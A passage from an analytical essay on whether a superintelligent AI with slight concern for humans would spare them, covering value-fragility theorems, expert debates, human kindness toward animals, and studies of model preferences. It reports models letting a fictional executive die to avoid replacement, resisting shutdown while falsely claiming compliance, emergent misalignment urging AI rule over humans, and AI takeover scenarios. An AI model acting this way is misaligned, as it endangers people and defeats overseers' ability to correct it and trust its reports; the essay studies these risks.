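| It puts digital copies of everyone's brains in a simulation | The first to master the simulation rule it permanently | Only as uploads |

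None of these is a wonderful future, which is the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares were using. But people survive in at least four of the seven, although the list exists to show how a small concern can fail. It therefore supports the claim about near misses much better for flourishing than for survival. (Survival isn't everything, of course. Some people would rather die than live in the world of the third row.)

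We can't use the list to estimate how often each outcome would occur. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the cases as illustrations, and they expect that reality would never start down this path or would take a much weirder one.

### What happens to whatever a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave a mathematical version of the worry about partial loading. Their model has a human who cares about several things and a robot whose goal mentions only some of them:

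1. The world has *L* attributes, and the human is better off with more of any of them.
2. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.
3. The human gives the robot a goal that mentions fewer than *L* attributes. The robot always wants more of those, and the others don't affect its goal at all.
4. The robot keeps changing the world until it has achieved its goal as fully as the limits allow.

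The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. This is because if an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal.

That might not be a disaster if the lowest level is tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which the human ends up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, the conditions are that any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad for the human, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

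Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each of these is measured by a number. The designers' utility is the sum of the four numbers, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement.

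| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A possible start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Best for the human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Best for the goal | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The human may gain at first, as the system raises revenue from a low level. Later the system takes everything from diversity and well-being, and the human ends up worse off than before. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their own version, this happened whichever two attributes the goal included.

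What the theorem implies for an AI with a little concern for humans depends on what its goal leaves out. If the AI sets aside a billionth of its resources for people and wants them alive and comfortable, but has no notion of freedom, the model predicts that they will live in comfort with as little freedom as possible. It predicts that they die only if survival is also missing from the goal, or if the AI will trade survival for something else in the goal.

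The model also treats attributes as separate and competing for resources, but some can't be provided without others. For example, an AI can't keep people comfortable while starving them, though it could replace them with others who are easier to please.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two ways to avoid the loss. First, the robot can pursue a suitably chosen goal without making the human worse off if it leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was. Second, the human can keep revising the goal as the world changes, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources, change things faster than the human can react, or interfere with the revisions. They thought the first would be hard in practice because the list of things to leave alone is long and mostly unknown. Critics of claim two similarly propose that an AI could leave people as they are or ask them what they want.

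### Wrong trade-offs and missing information

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), by researchers at Dovetail Research, studies an AI whose goal includes *everything* people care about but trades some things off against others at the wrong rates. The researchers proved that for every outcome in which nobody can have more of one thing without having less of another, some goal of this kind would lead a sufficiently powerful AI there. That includes whichever of these outcomes people like least.

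*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?*, an informal account, describes an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off between the two, it serves as many meals as possible and gives up on satisfaction completely.

How much people lose when an AI's values differ from theirs depends on which outcomes are possible. Suppose *a* and *b* are amounts of two goods, and people value an outcome at 2*a* + *b* while the AI values it at *a* + 2*b*. If *a*² + *b*² can't exceed 1, the AI's preferred outcome gives people 80% of the most they could have. If instead *a* + *b* can't exceed 1, they get half. For people to do much worse, the weights would have to be more unequal, or the options would have to include something terrible, such as great happiness for newly created minds and death for everyone alive now.

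Another of Dovetail's theorems covers a training process that checks an AI's values against human values but allows some error. In a world with a continuous range of states, a completely catastrophic set of values can always pass the check. The proof takes the human values and adds a very thin spike at the worst possible outcome, so that the AI likes that outcome best. The researchers concede that such values are not particularly natural. Their theorems show that a near miss can be terrible but, as they also acknowledge, not how likely that is. One could try to estimate the likelihood by assuming that simpler values are more likely, but they found that the estimate could be made as high or low as one liked by changing how simplicity is measured.

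Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to claim two, because they ask only for safety. They compare a robot that moves at random with a superintelligent robot that has a random goal. The first will probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world about as good as it is now. The second will rearrange the world and leave almost nothing that people value. They set a threshold between these outcomes and call anything below it catastrophic.

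They proved that to stay above the threshold, the designer must give the AI at least

*D* / *p*

bits of information about what people want. Here *p* is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking whichever outcome is easiest to achieve. *D* measures how far the threshold lies above what random goals achieve. The division by *p* reflects the need for contingency plans, since an AI that knows of one safe outcome needs another if the first turns out to be impossible.

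Suppose random goals reliably score about a millionth. With a threshold of 0.5, *D* is about 9 bits, and with a threshold of 0.1 it is about 1.5. Lowering the threshold fivefold therefore reduces the minimum information about sixfold. If *p* is one in a million, the designer needs at least 9 million bits for the higher threshold and 1.5 million for the lower.

So the theorem doesn't support the claim that a modest goal takes nearly as much knowledge as an ambitious one. It does suggest that even a modest goal could take a great deal of knowledge, depending on the actual quantities involved. The 1.5 million bits in this example are less than a fifth of a megabyte. In Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities for the goal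 of keeping people alive.

The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. A second version assumes that the AI generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Human values are more regular than this. Anyone who knows that famine is bad in France knows that it is bad in Peru, and a language model has learned many such patterns before anyone trains it to pursue a goal. The theorems also apply only to an AI with a fixed goal about outcomes, not to one that follows rules about its own actions or keeps learning what people want.

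### How much the AI has to get right

Christiano and Soares argued at length in 2023 about how narrow a target a little concern is. Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today might well enjoy their future. He doubted that an AI would find that way, because there are many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of a weaker creature and he thought humans had settled on an unusual one. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences, for instance, would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

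Christiano thought this made the target look much narrower than it is. If you try to help some creatures and they hate what you are doing, you can try something else. People normally respect the independence of those they help and their wishes about their own lives. You could learn that the creatures didn't want you to murder them without working out their extrapolated volition, which is alignment researchers' term for what they would want if they were wiser and better informed.

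Soares answered that he was worried less about help that people would hate than about people agreeing to each step and ending up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start. Many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. In the same way, an AI that gave people power before they had the wisdom to use it could ruin them while doing only what they asked.

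This is a serious danger for an AI that grants wishes, but it doesn't show that a small concern would fail to keep people alive. Another participant pointed out that someone who worries about harming aliens by helping them can leave them alone. Soares thought humans probably wouldn't do that. He guessed that people who met a young alien species would want to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted, and that an AI would have its own equivalent of friendship to teach.

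By the end, Soares and Christiano had identified much of what they disagreed about. Soares could believe that a wish to grant every request within a budget might arise in many kinds of mind, but he was far more sceptical about a wish to do right by people in a way they would find reasonable, which Christiano seemed to him to regard as simple and natural. Soares also said the conversation was moving him towards thinking that an AI with random goals would keep existing humans and "warp them in some direction it prefers", instead of killing them. He thought the argument that goals about existing creatures are common was good enough to give this a chance of at least one in a thousand.

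One in a thousand is still very low, and he wasn't sure what he would conclude. But an AI that warps people has some concern about them, so this possibility counts against claim two if survival is the standard.

Vladimir Nesov, another participant, proposed a simpler and much less demanding kind of concern. As a first approximation, the AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, give them some resources and not intervene. He thought that talk of preferences encourages an AI to look for ways to improve people's lives, whereas talk of boundaries encourages it to offer them acceptable options without manipulating them. His proposal is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy, and it has an important advantage because an AI that leaves everything inside the boundary unchanged doesn't need a list of what people value there.

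However, the boundary would have to include the climate, the sunlight and enough land to grow food, because a line around people's bodies would let the AI take the farmland. The AI would probably also want an exception that let it stop people from building a rival. Nesov noted that people inside a closed system can also destroy themselves, as we may be about to do with AI. Even so, a superintelligence could describe the physical conditions people need to survive much more briefly than everything that makes their lives worth living.

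As a rough illustration, suppose a wonderful future requires an AI to get 20 things right, survival requires only three of them, and the AI has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right. It would get all 20 right about 1% of the time and the three about 51% of the time, so survival would be more than 40 times as likely as a wonderful future. But if all 20 depend on the same piece of understanding, so that the AI gets either all of them right or none, the two outcomes are equally likely.

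A wonderful future for people alive today includes their survival, so survival can't be harder to achieve. Claim two looks reasonable if a little concern has to produce a wonderful future, because an AI would have to get nearly all the same things right as for full concern. If a little concern only has to keep people alive, claim two holds only if an AI would get either all of those things right or none of them, or if partial success would still kill everyone for some other reason.

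### Pointing at what people want

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suggest that instilling concern for humans might depend entirely on one piece of understanding. In a note in the supplement, they write that developers wouldn't have to list every human value with its proper weight, which would be hopeless. Developers could, in principle, give an AI a goal that points at humanity and at whatever humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser.

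An exchange in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2009 essay shows how much work this could save. One reader noted that the chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with a function of about 8,000 parts. Someone who lost them all could build an equally good player knowing only that its purpose was to win at chess. Another reader replied that humans are different because the parts *are* what we care about. That is a good reason not to replace human values with a simpler purpose, such as reproduction. But an AI that aimed at whatever people cared about could find the parts by studying people.

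Yudkowsky and Soares still think this is far beyond current training methods. The AI would have to get the right notions of "humanity" and of what humans are trying to do. They also think it matters much more that the AI be willing to let people correct it when they discover a mistake, and that this willingness would be hard to preserve as the AI became more capable.

Their concession makes full concern easier to instil than the fragility of value suggests, because an AI would need one good pointer instead of hundreds of separate values. It also narrows the gap between full concern and a little concern, since an AI with the right pointer would know what to do for people whether it gave them a billionth of its resources or all of them. The narrower gap supports claim two. But claim two is alarming only if full concern is hard to instil, and the concession makes full concern look less hopeless.

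Even with this concession, a little concern could still be easier to instil than full concern in some cases. An AI may need to work out what people would want if they were wiser in order to produce a wonderful future, but it could keep them alive using a much cruder guide to what they want, such as what they say when it asks whether they want to die. Some crude guides would still fail, because an AI could threaten people into giving the right answer or breed people who gave it gladly. It would have to care about the answers that people alive now would give before it changed them.

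### Whether the concern would last

Soares's version of claim two also requires the AI's concern to survive reflection. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, gave the clearest reason to doubt that it would. He thought an AI about as capable as a human might well have something like kindness towards existing beings. But concepts such as "existing", "weak" and "preferences" rest on many hidden assumptions, and he expected a mind that understood the world much better to replace them with others.

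He drew a comparison with religion. Someone from an earlier age might be shocked that future people would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. People today don't feel they have abandoned a value by neglecting the gods, because they no longer think there is anything there to care about. A superintelligence might come to see the wishes of present-day humans in a similar way. It might also decide that it owes kindness equally to all the minds that could exist, or that some idealised human deserves it more than we do.

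Habryka expected that he himself might stop giving special consideration to beings who happened to be alive in 2022. This weakens his argument for claim two, because his point applies to humans as much as to AIs. If careful reflection leads away from protecting existing people, an AI with full concern for human values might not protect them either.

Christiano and Greenblatt doubted that it does. Christiano thought that strict impartiality between existing and possible people was rare outside utilitarianism, and that humans who reflected at length would not lose 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures. Greenblatt said he might be willing to end copies of himself to free their resources for something better, but largely because he would agree to it. He expected most people, on reflection, to want to preserve anyone who didn't want to die.

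An AI that knew its idea of kindness might change would also have a reason to preserve people in the meantime, because it could stop protecting them later but could not easily bring them back. If waiting took only about a billionth of its resources, even a small chance that it would go on caring about people could justify it. This argument is less comforting if the AI can finish reflecting within days of taking over.

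Competition might eliminate the concern even if reflection did not. One participant in a later discussion argued that if AIs design their successors and compete for resources, those that use no resources on humans will gradually replace the rest. Greenblatt replied that an AI with a small concern could put its long-term power first and still keep the concern. The arithmetic supports his reply when the sacrifice is small. A line of AIs that gave up a billionth of its growth in every generation would still have 99.9% of its rivals' resources after a million generations. But sparing people takes a much larger share of resources in an all-out race, and Greenblatt agreed that an AI with only a small concern might then be unable to spare them.

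### Whether an AI that cared would take over

Most of these questions arise only if an AI takes over, and an AI that cared about people in the right way might not, since most people would object. Carlsmith has examined how the fragility of value affects whether an AI would take over. If a takeover were extremely easy, even a fairly virtuous AI might find a way to take control without violating its principles. It might do so even if a world run by humans would already give it 99% of what it wanted. In that case, an AI could take over without having badly wrong values, and the fragility of value would matter mostly for what it did next.

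If a takeover were difficult, fragility could also give an AI more reason to risk one. An AI with values slightly different from ours might find a future run by humans almost worthless, just as humans might find its future worthless. Carlsmith thinks an AI might still be content with human control if many of its goals were short-term, or if it strongly objected to what a takeover would involve.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also criticises one of the central arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The essay is part of a series about using the labour of increasingly powerful AIs safely by controlling both their motivations and their options. This approach gives developers a less demanding aim than full concern, because an AI that never gets the chance to reshape the world doesn't need values that would be safe if it did. The approach helps to prevent a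 takeover, but it gives people no protection after one.

After a takeover, there would be less reason to expect the AI to care about people. Suppose that 30 of every 100 AIs able to take over respect people's wishes and the other 70 do not. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second take over, AIs that respect people's wishes carry out 3 of the 38 takeovers, or about 8%, although they make up 30% of the AIs able to take over.

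This kind of selection would remove AIs that have full concern for people or firm rules against overriding them. It would hardly affect an AI that gave people's survival a weight of one billionth, because such a slight preference would seldom outweigh the gains from taking over. So an AI that has taken over is more likely to want people kept alive than to give them much say in how they live.

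## Weigh the evidence from humans and from present AI models

Humans evolved to care about much weaker creatures without anybody planning it, and they are the only known example of powerful minds that came to do so. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano thought it safe to say that people would together spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weaker creatures happened to exist. He therefore found it odd to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way, a million times less, when humans are so far above that.

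### What people spend on animals

The world produces goods and services worth about $110 trillion a year, and a millionth of that is $110 million. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which works only in England and Wales, spends more than that. A 2020 report led by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, put the world's spending on conserving nature at $124 billion to $143 billion a year, which is more than a thousandth of world output. Much of this money buys things people want for themselves, such as clean water and healthy fisheries. Even if only one dollar in a hundred were spent for the animals' own sake, that would be over ten times Christiano's millionth.

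The number is right, but it measures something slightly different from what Christiano described. Conservation mostly protects species and landscapes, and does little for what a deer wants when wolves are eating it. Soares doubted that humans have the kind of concern Christiano meant. He said he might pay $5 for all fish to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could instead teach them the meaning of friendship. He thought people would want the same for young aliens.

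People also do animals enormous harm. They kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that livestock now outweigh wild mammals about 14 to 1, and that the total mass of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth of what it was before humans spread. One participant in a later discussion concluded that human kindness is a discouraging precedent, because people put far more resources into things animals would hate than into helping them.

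Christiano answered that people kill cows because it meaningfully helps them get something else they want, and that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small reason. Factory farming shows that most people care less about a chicken than about cheap meat, but it doesn't show that they don't care at all. If sparing every chicken cost people a billionth of their income, they would probably do it. Factory farming is better evidence for a different danger, that an AI with a particular use for humans might keep them in terrible conditions even if it cared about them slightly.

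The history of extinctions suggests that people spare other species more when they are richer. Hunters probably helped to wipe out most of the largest land mammals outside Africa when people were few and poor. People hunted Steller's sea cows to extinction within 27 years of the species' discovery in 1741. Since 1500, fewer than 2% of mammal species have died out, and most of the money for conservation has come in the last half century, when people were richer than ever. This is another difficulty, because an AI would be at its poorest in the first years after a takeover, when people would most need its restraint. Unlike the hunters, though, it would know how rich it was about to become and what it would be losing for good.

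### The accidents behind human kindness

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that humans are kind, but think this depended on a series of accidents that AI training won't repeat. They trace several in *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website:

- **Empathy.** Our ancestors needed to predict one another. Because their brains were alike, each could do this by imagining being the other, and the imagined feelings leaked into their own. That may be why you wince when someone drops a rock on their toe.
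- **Blurred kinship.** Friendship, romantic love and family love evolved before our ancestors could work out explicitly who was a relative or a useful ally, so the feelings merged into a general goodwill. An alien species that was better at mathematics might have evolved an instinct that distinguished precisely between those who shared half its genes and those who shared an eighth.
- **Culture.** The Christian belief that God made everyone played a large part in ending most slavery. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think humanity could have reached the same point without it, but they doubt that history supports this.

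Yudkowsky gave part of this account in an earlier essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his early writing. He argues that evolution could have given people an abstract desire for their relatives to get what they want, but that this would first have required a definition of wanting. The ability to mirror other people's feelings already existed, so sympathy required only a small further change.

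An AI has to learn about people from the outside because it doesn't start with a humanlike brain or body to use as a template. Yudkowsky and Soares would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think such care is much less likely to appear in an AI trained to predict text and solve artificial problems.

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues against the hope that AIs will learn kindness because training rewards it. Kindness helped our ancestors win allies and trust, but other traits could do the same, such as a record of honesty or a mind that others can easily inspect, and training might produce one of those instead. Even an AI that came to care about its allies' goals might share only some of them, lose patience sooner than a human would, or treat different things as cheating. Soares expects a mind very different from ours to differ in many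 such details and to end up with something we wouldn't recognise as kindness.

Soares also doubts that kindness would survive an AI's examination of itself. Suppose an AI is kind only when there is a smiling person in front of its camera. If it noticed the inconsistency, it might extend its kindness to people it can't see, or it might drop the kindness altogether. Soares compares this to a person who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a faint doubt about it, and who eventually stops because of the doubt, even though the enjoyment was stronger at first.

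That example can support either side. Soares describes a person who starts with a very weak motive and becomes kinder through reflection. If a faint doubt about sneering can grow into a firm principle, a faint concern for humans might too. His argument is a good reason to be unsure how reflection will change an AI's concern, but it doesn't show that the change would go in only one direction.

The argument about empathy also looks weaker for language models than for AIs in general. A language model learns to write as thousands of people, including people in pain, and it uses the same network when it writes as an AI assistant. Its representations of other people and of its own character may therefore overlap a good deal, even though it has no body.

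### Many causes

Yudkowsky listed about ten things that made humans kind, to show how special our case was. Christiano objected on statistical grounds. If ten separate causes each add some kindness, a species that lacks a few of them will probably still have others. A long list therefore makes it less likely that humans are an extreme case, because good luck with one cause tends to offset bad luck with another.

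It matters whether the causes add up or all have to be present. Suppose there are ten causes, each with an independent 30% chance of arising in an intelligent species.

| How kindness arises | Share of species that are kind |
|---|---|
| Any one cause is enough | 97% |
| All ten are necessary | 6 in a million |

Christiano thought the items on the list looked like separate contributions, and nothing in Yudkowsky and Soares's account shows that they all have to occur together. For example, empathy makes people kinder even in cultures without a universal religion. But the argument works only if the causes are also independent, which is doubtful for AIs. Most of the human causes come from living in small groups of related animals, which AIs have never done, so an AI may lack nearly all of them at once.

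The case for expecting kindness from AIs therefore has to rest on causes specific to AIs. Christiano noted that developers train models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and then train them in a setting where being kind to humans is a very good strategy. People also strongly expect AIs to appear kind. He could imagine two AIs dismissing the idea that evolved creatures would be kind, just as people dismiss it about AIs.

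One counterargument impressed Christiano. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were fairly stupid, and had little time to adjust them after people became clever enough to pursue their own interests by reasoning. With more time, evolution might have removed human kindness. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so training might remove an AI's kindness. Christiano replied that continued training would do this only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage in training. That is unlikely when the training consists of helping customers, but more likely when the AI is competing with other AIs or scoring points for profit.

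### What one example can show

Another objection is that humans have picked a trait they already knew they had, then predicted that AIs will have it too. Any intelligent species might do the same with its own odd habits. Humans like ice cream and music, but that gives us little reason to expect an AI to like them.

Christiano argued that kindness is different because we would ask about it even if humans were not kind. Any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will spare it. So humans are a fair sample, though a sample of only one.

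A single example can be surprisingly strong evidence. Suppose you think there is a 95% chance that kindness appears in only 1% of intelligent species, and a 5% chance that it appears in 90% of them. You then find that the first species you examine is kind. That result is 90 times as likely if kindness is common as if it is rare, so you should now be about 83% sure that it is common.

So far this applies only to evolved species. If you give only a one-in-five chance that what holds for them also holds for AIs, and assume that otherwise no AI will be kind, the chance that a given AI is kind is about 15%. To get it below 1%, you would have to be almost 99% sure that the human example has no bearing on AIs. The starting numbers are invented, but they show why Christiano could accept a probability "somewhat lower" than 50% and yet call a figure near zero a joke.

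Soares understood the argument in much the same way, paraphrasing it as saying that the details of human history might bring the chance down from 50% to 10%, but hardly to 0.1%. He replied that Christiano's target was also chosen to fit the outcome, since "kindness" here means the particular way humans care about others, one of many possible ways. This reply is stronger if the AI has to help people as they would wish than if it only has to leave them alive. Soares wasn't sure he would be more than 90% confident that AIs would leave people dead.

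Another participant thought Christiano had overestimated human kindness. Humanity has produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and millions of fairly ordinary people followed each of them. If AIs inherit their values from human writing, they could end up anywhere in that range. This is a good reason to expect AIs to vary, but a weaker reason to expect indifference, because even the followers of murderous leaders usually cared about somebody.

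### What models choose when researchers ask

Present AI models provide more than one example, and researchers can question them directly. In the best-known study of this kind, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers then looked for a score for each outcome that would together predict the choices.

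They found that larger models' choices fitted such scores better. The largest models also contradicted themselves less, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A in under 1% of the cases checked. To compare lives, the researchers used curves of the form

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people saved and *a* and *b* depend on who they are. By finding the numbers that gave equal scores, they could work out how many people from one country were worth one person from another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, seemed willing to give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

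These results depend heavily on how researchers word the question, so they may not show that models have strong and rather strange opinions about which humans matter. Such opinions, if real, could easily survive in a more powerful system. One reader noticed that the experiment asked whether the model preferred a world where one group had been saved or a world where another had, without stating that the other group would then die. When he reran it with the deaths stated, most of GPT-4o's apparent bias disappeared.

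| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Wording that says who dies |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The reader also found that, 68% of the time, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, chose to receive $30 over the news that a stranger had been saved from a terminal illness. With the clearer wording, it chose the stranger's life more than 99.9% of the time. Mazeika replied that he couldn't reproduce the first result, and that the prompts were meant to compare two pieces of news. He agreed that the models don't have a single set of values that applies everywhere. He also reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

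Forcing a model to choose may also make it appear to have preferences it lacks. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o ranked countries when a four-point scale made it favour one country's people, but consistently valued everyone equally when a five-point scale included a neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that 24 models answered "equal preference" or "depends" to 48% to 100% of questions about their preferences when those answers were allowed.

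The rankings of nationalities therefore look like poor evidence of what models care about. The simpler finding that a model picks a stranger's life over a little money when it understands the choice seems more reliable and is closer to the subject of claim two, although the model is still only choosing between two sentences.

### Whether those preferences affect what models do

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. They first repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues on seven models, and the resulting scores predicted 94% of choices that hadn't been used to calculate them. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt promised that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome,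 such as saving a number of people of a given nationality. Other models compared the texts in pairs without knowing what had been promised.

| What the prompts changed | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
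| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure, from 8,400 pairs, is indistinguishable from chance. A simple instruction was enough to get better work from the models, but the prospect of saving the people they favoured had no visible effect. This makes it less likely that models have secret loyalties to certain nationalities, but also less likely that a model which prefers people to live will act on that preference. The last row is more encouraging, because the models did worse work when success would lead to harm. Training may have taught them to avoid taking part in harm without giving them much drive to prevent it, and an AI like that might refuse to kill people but let them starve.

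*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested concern for humans more directly by putting models in charge of businesses such as farms and factories. In each of 1,428 scenarios, the model had to choose between an option that achieved its goal but harmed people, for instance by causing minor injuries, and one that avoided the harm but was less effective at achieving the goal. Another 1,012 scenarios were similar, but the harm was to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

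| Model | Avoided harming people | Pursued the goal when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

When Simhi and colleagues asked which option was more harmful, the models' answers mostly matched those of human judges, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their failures. The models differed in how much weight they gave to harm. All of them chose the harmful option less often when it would affect 15% of people instead of 5%, so even Qwen's choices were somewhat sensitive to harm.

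Claude Sonnet 4 did best at protecting people, but it protected the furniture nearly as often. That suggests a general aversion to causing damage rather than a specific concern for people. If so, its concern has slightly the wrong content. An AI with this aversion would leave people alive if it could avoid all damage, but if it had to damage something, it might treat a person and a chair much the same. Simhi and colleagues' scenarios can't show whether the model puts people first, since none of them makes it choose between harming a person and damaging furniture.

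The harms in their scenarios are also much less serious than death. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested a scenario in which a fictional executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Most of the models they tested were willing to cancel it, although the researchers acknowledged that the setup was contrived. The result is disturbing, but the scenario tests whether a model will kill someone who threatens it. An AI with a small concern for people might well do that and still go to a little trouble to spare the rest of humanity.

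Newer models still sometimes put themselves first. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models decisions about their own future, such as whether to accept being shut down or to hand their work to a replacement. A simulated person explained the decision over several turns, and the models could act through simulated tools. The models resisted in 26.4% of runs, and in 70% of those runs the person didn't get the outcome they needed. The rate of resistance ranged from 64% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon, so it seems to depend heavily on how a company trains each model.

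The test was designed to measure whether models resisted decisions about themselves, not how much they cared about people. It is relevant here mainly because what the models said was a poor guide to what they did. In 43% of the cases of resistance, the model appeared to comply in conversation, but the record of its actions showed that it had never taken the step it promised or claimed to have taken. Evidence about concern for humans that comes only from conversation is suspect for the same reason.

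### Whether good values come as a bundle

An AI is less likely to acquire only some human values if values tend to develop together, as parts of a single character. The best evidence that they do comes from experiments in which bad values seemed to develop together.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then began to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and to argue that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they changed the training examples so that the user asked for the same insecure code for a class on security, the effect didn't appear.

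*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. The effect also appeared in models that had never had safety training, and when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. Rewards give a model far less information than examples do, so the researchers took this result to suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

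They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour, and they called the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o behave badly, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Some of the retrained reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" character in their reasoning. About 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to remove the misalignment from a model that had learned to write insecure code.

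Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such characters. They trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in one model raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%, and weakening a feature in another model lowered the rate to about 1%. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination. The harmful training had also weakened features connected with empathy and with being an assistant.

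These results fit the idea that a model learns many characters from human writing, and that training mostly selects among them. If so, training a model to be honest and helpful may also instil a wish not to see people die, because honest and helpful people usually have that wish. An AI with every human value except one would then be unlikely.

But these traits are only loosely linked. Even the retrained models gave acceptable answers most of the time. In one model that Vetter and colleagues studied, three features each led to a different kind of bad behaviour, including megalomania and rigid views about gender. Wang and colleagues found that training a model to cheat on real coding tasks increased its deception and its sabotage of oversight without making it broadly misaligned. This is worrying because such training is closer to ordinary commercial training than training on malicious advice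 is. And when Vetter and colleagues trained models on the human-written stories themselves, the models didn't reliably become misaligned, but models trained on AI-written questions and answers based on the same material did. So the content of the stories alone can't explain how models take on the characters.

The experiments also show models picking up hostility and a desire for power, which are different from indifference. A villain who wants to rule the world usually wants people to rule. If AIs go wrong by becoming like the villains in human fiction, claim one is about the wrong danger, and people might survive under a ruler they would hate.

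Tight bundling would support claim two, because few AIs would then have a little concern for people without full concern. But this would be bad news only if the good bundle were hard to instil or easy to lose. The insecure code experiments show that a little careless training can push a model from one character towards another.

### From present behaviour to later preferences

Nobody can test how a model will treat people when it no longer needs their approval, so we have to extrapolate a long way from all this evidence. Sceptics think such extrapolation is barely justified. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the same values can produce very humane behaviour in training and different behaviour once an AI has far more options. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat because these kept our ancestors alive, but with modern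 technology the same taste leads people to ice cream.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would come to prefer human freedom merely by reading about it. They suspect that humans adopt odd preferences from their surroundings because of peer pressure and our tribal past. An AI that absorbed preferences from whatever it read would care about Hell about as much as Heaven, unless it had some bias towards the things people speak fondly of. This argument applies somewhat to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict all kinds of text, but less to the later stages, when developers deliberately reward the behaviour people like.

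Training for good behaviour makes that behaviour weaker evidence of lasting concern for people, though. Suppose that 30% of models have such concern, and that the other 70% behave well only because training rewarded it. Models in the first group pass a given test 99% of the time, and those in the second pass 95% of the time. A pass raises the chance that a model belongs to the first group from 30% to only 31%, while a failure lowers it to 8%. A hundred passes would raise it to 96% if the tests were independent, but they aren't, because a model that has learned what testers want to see will pass all hundred for the same reason.

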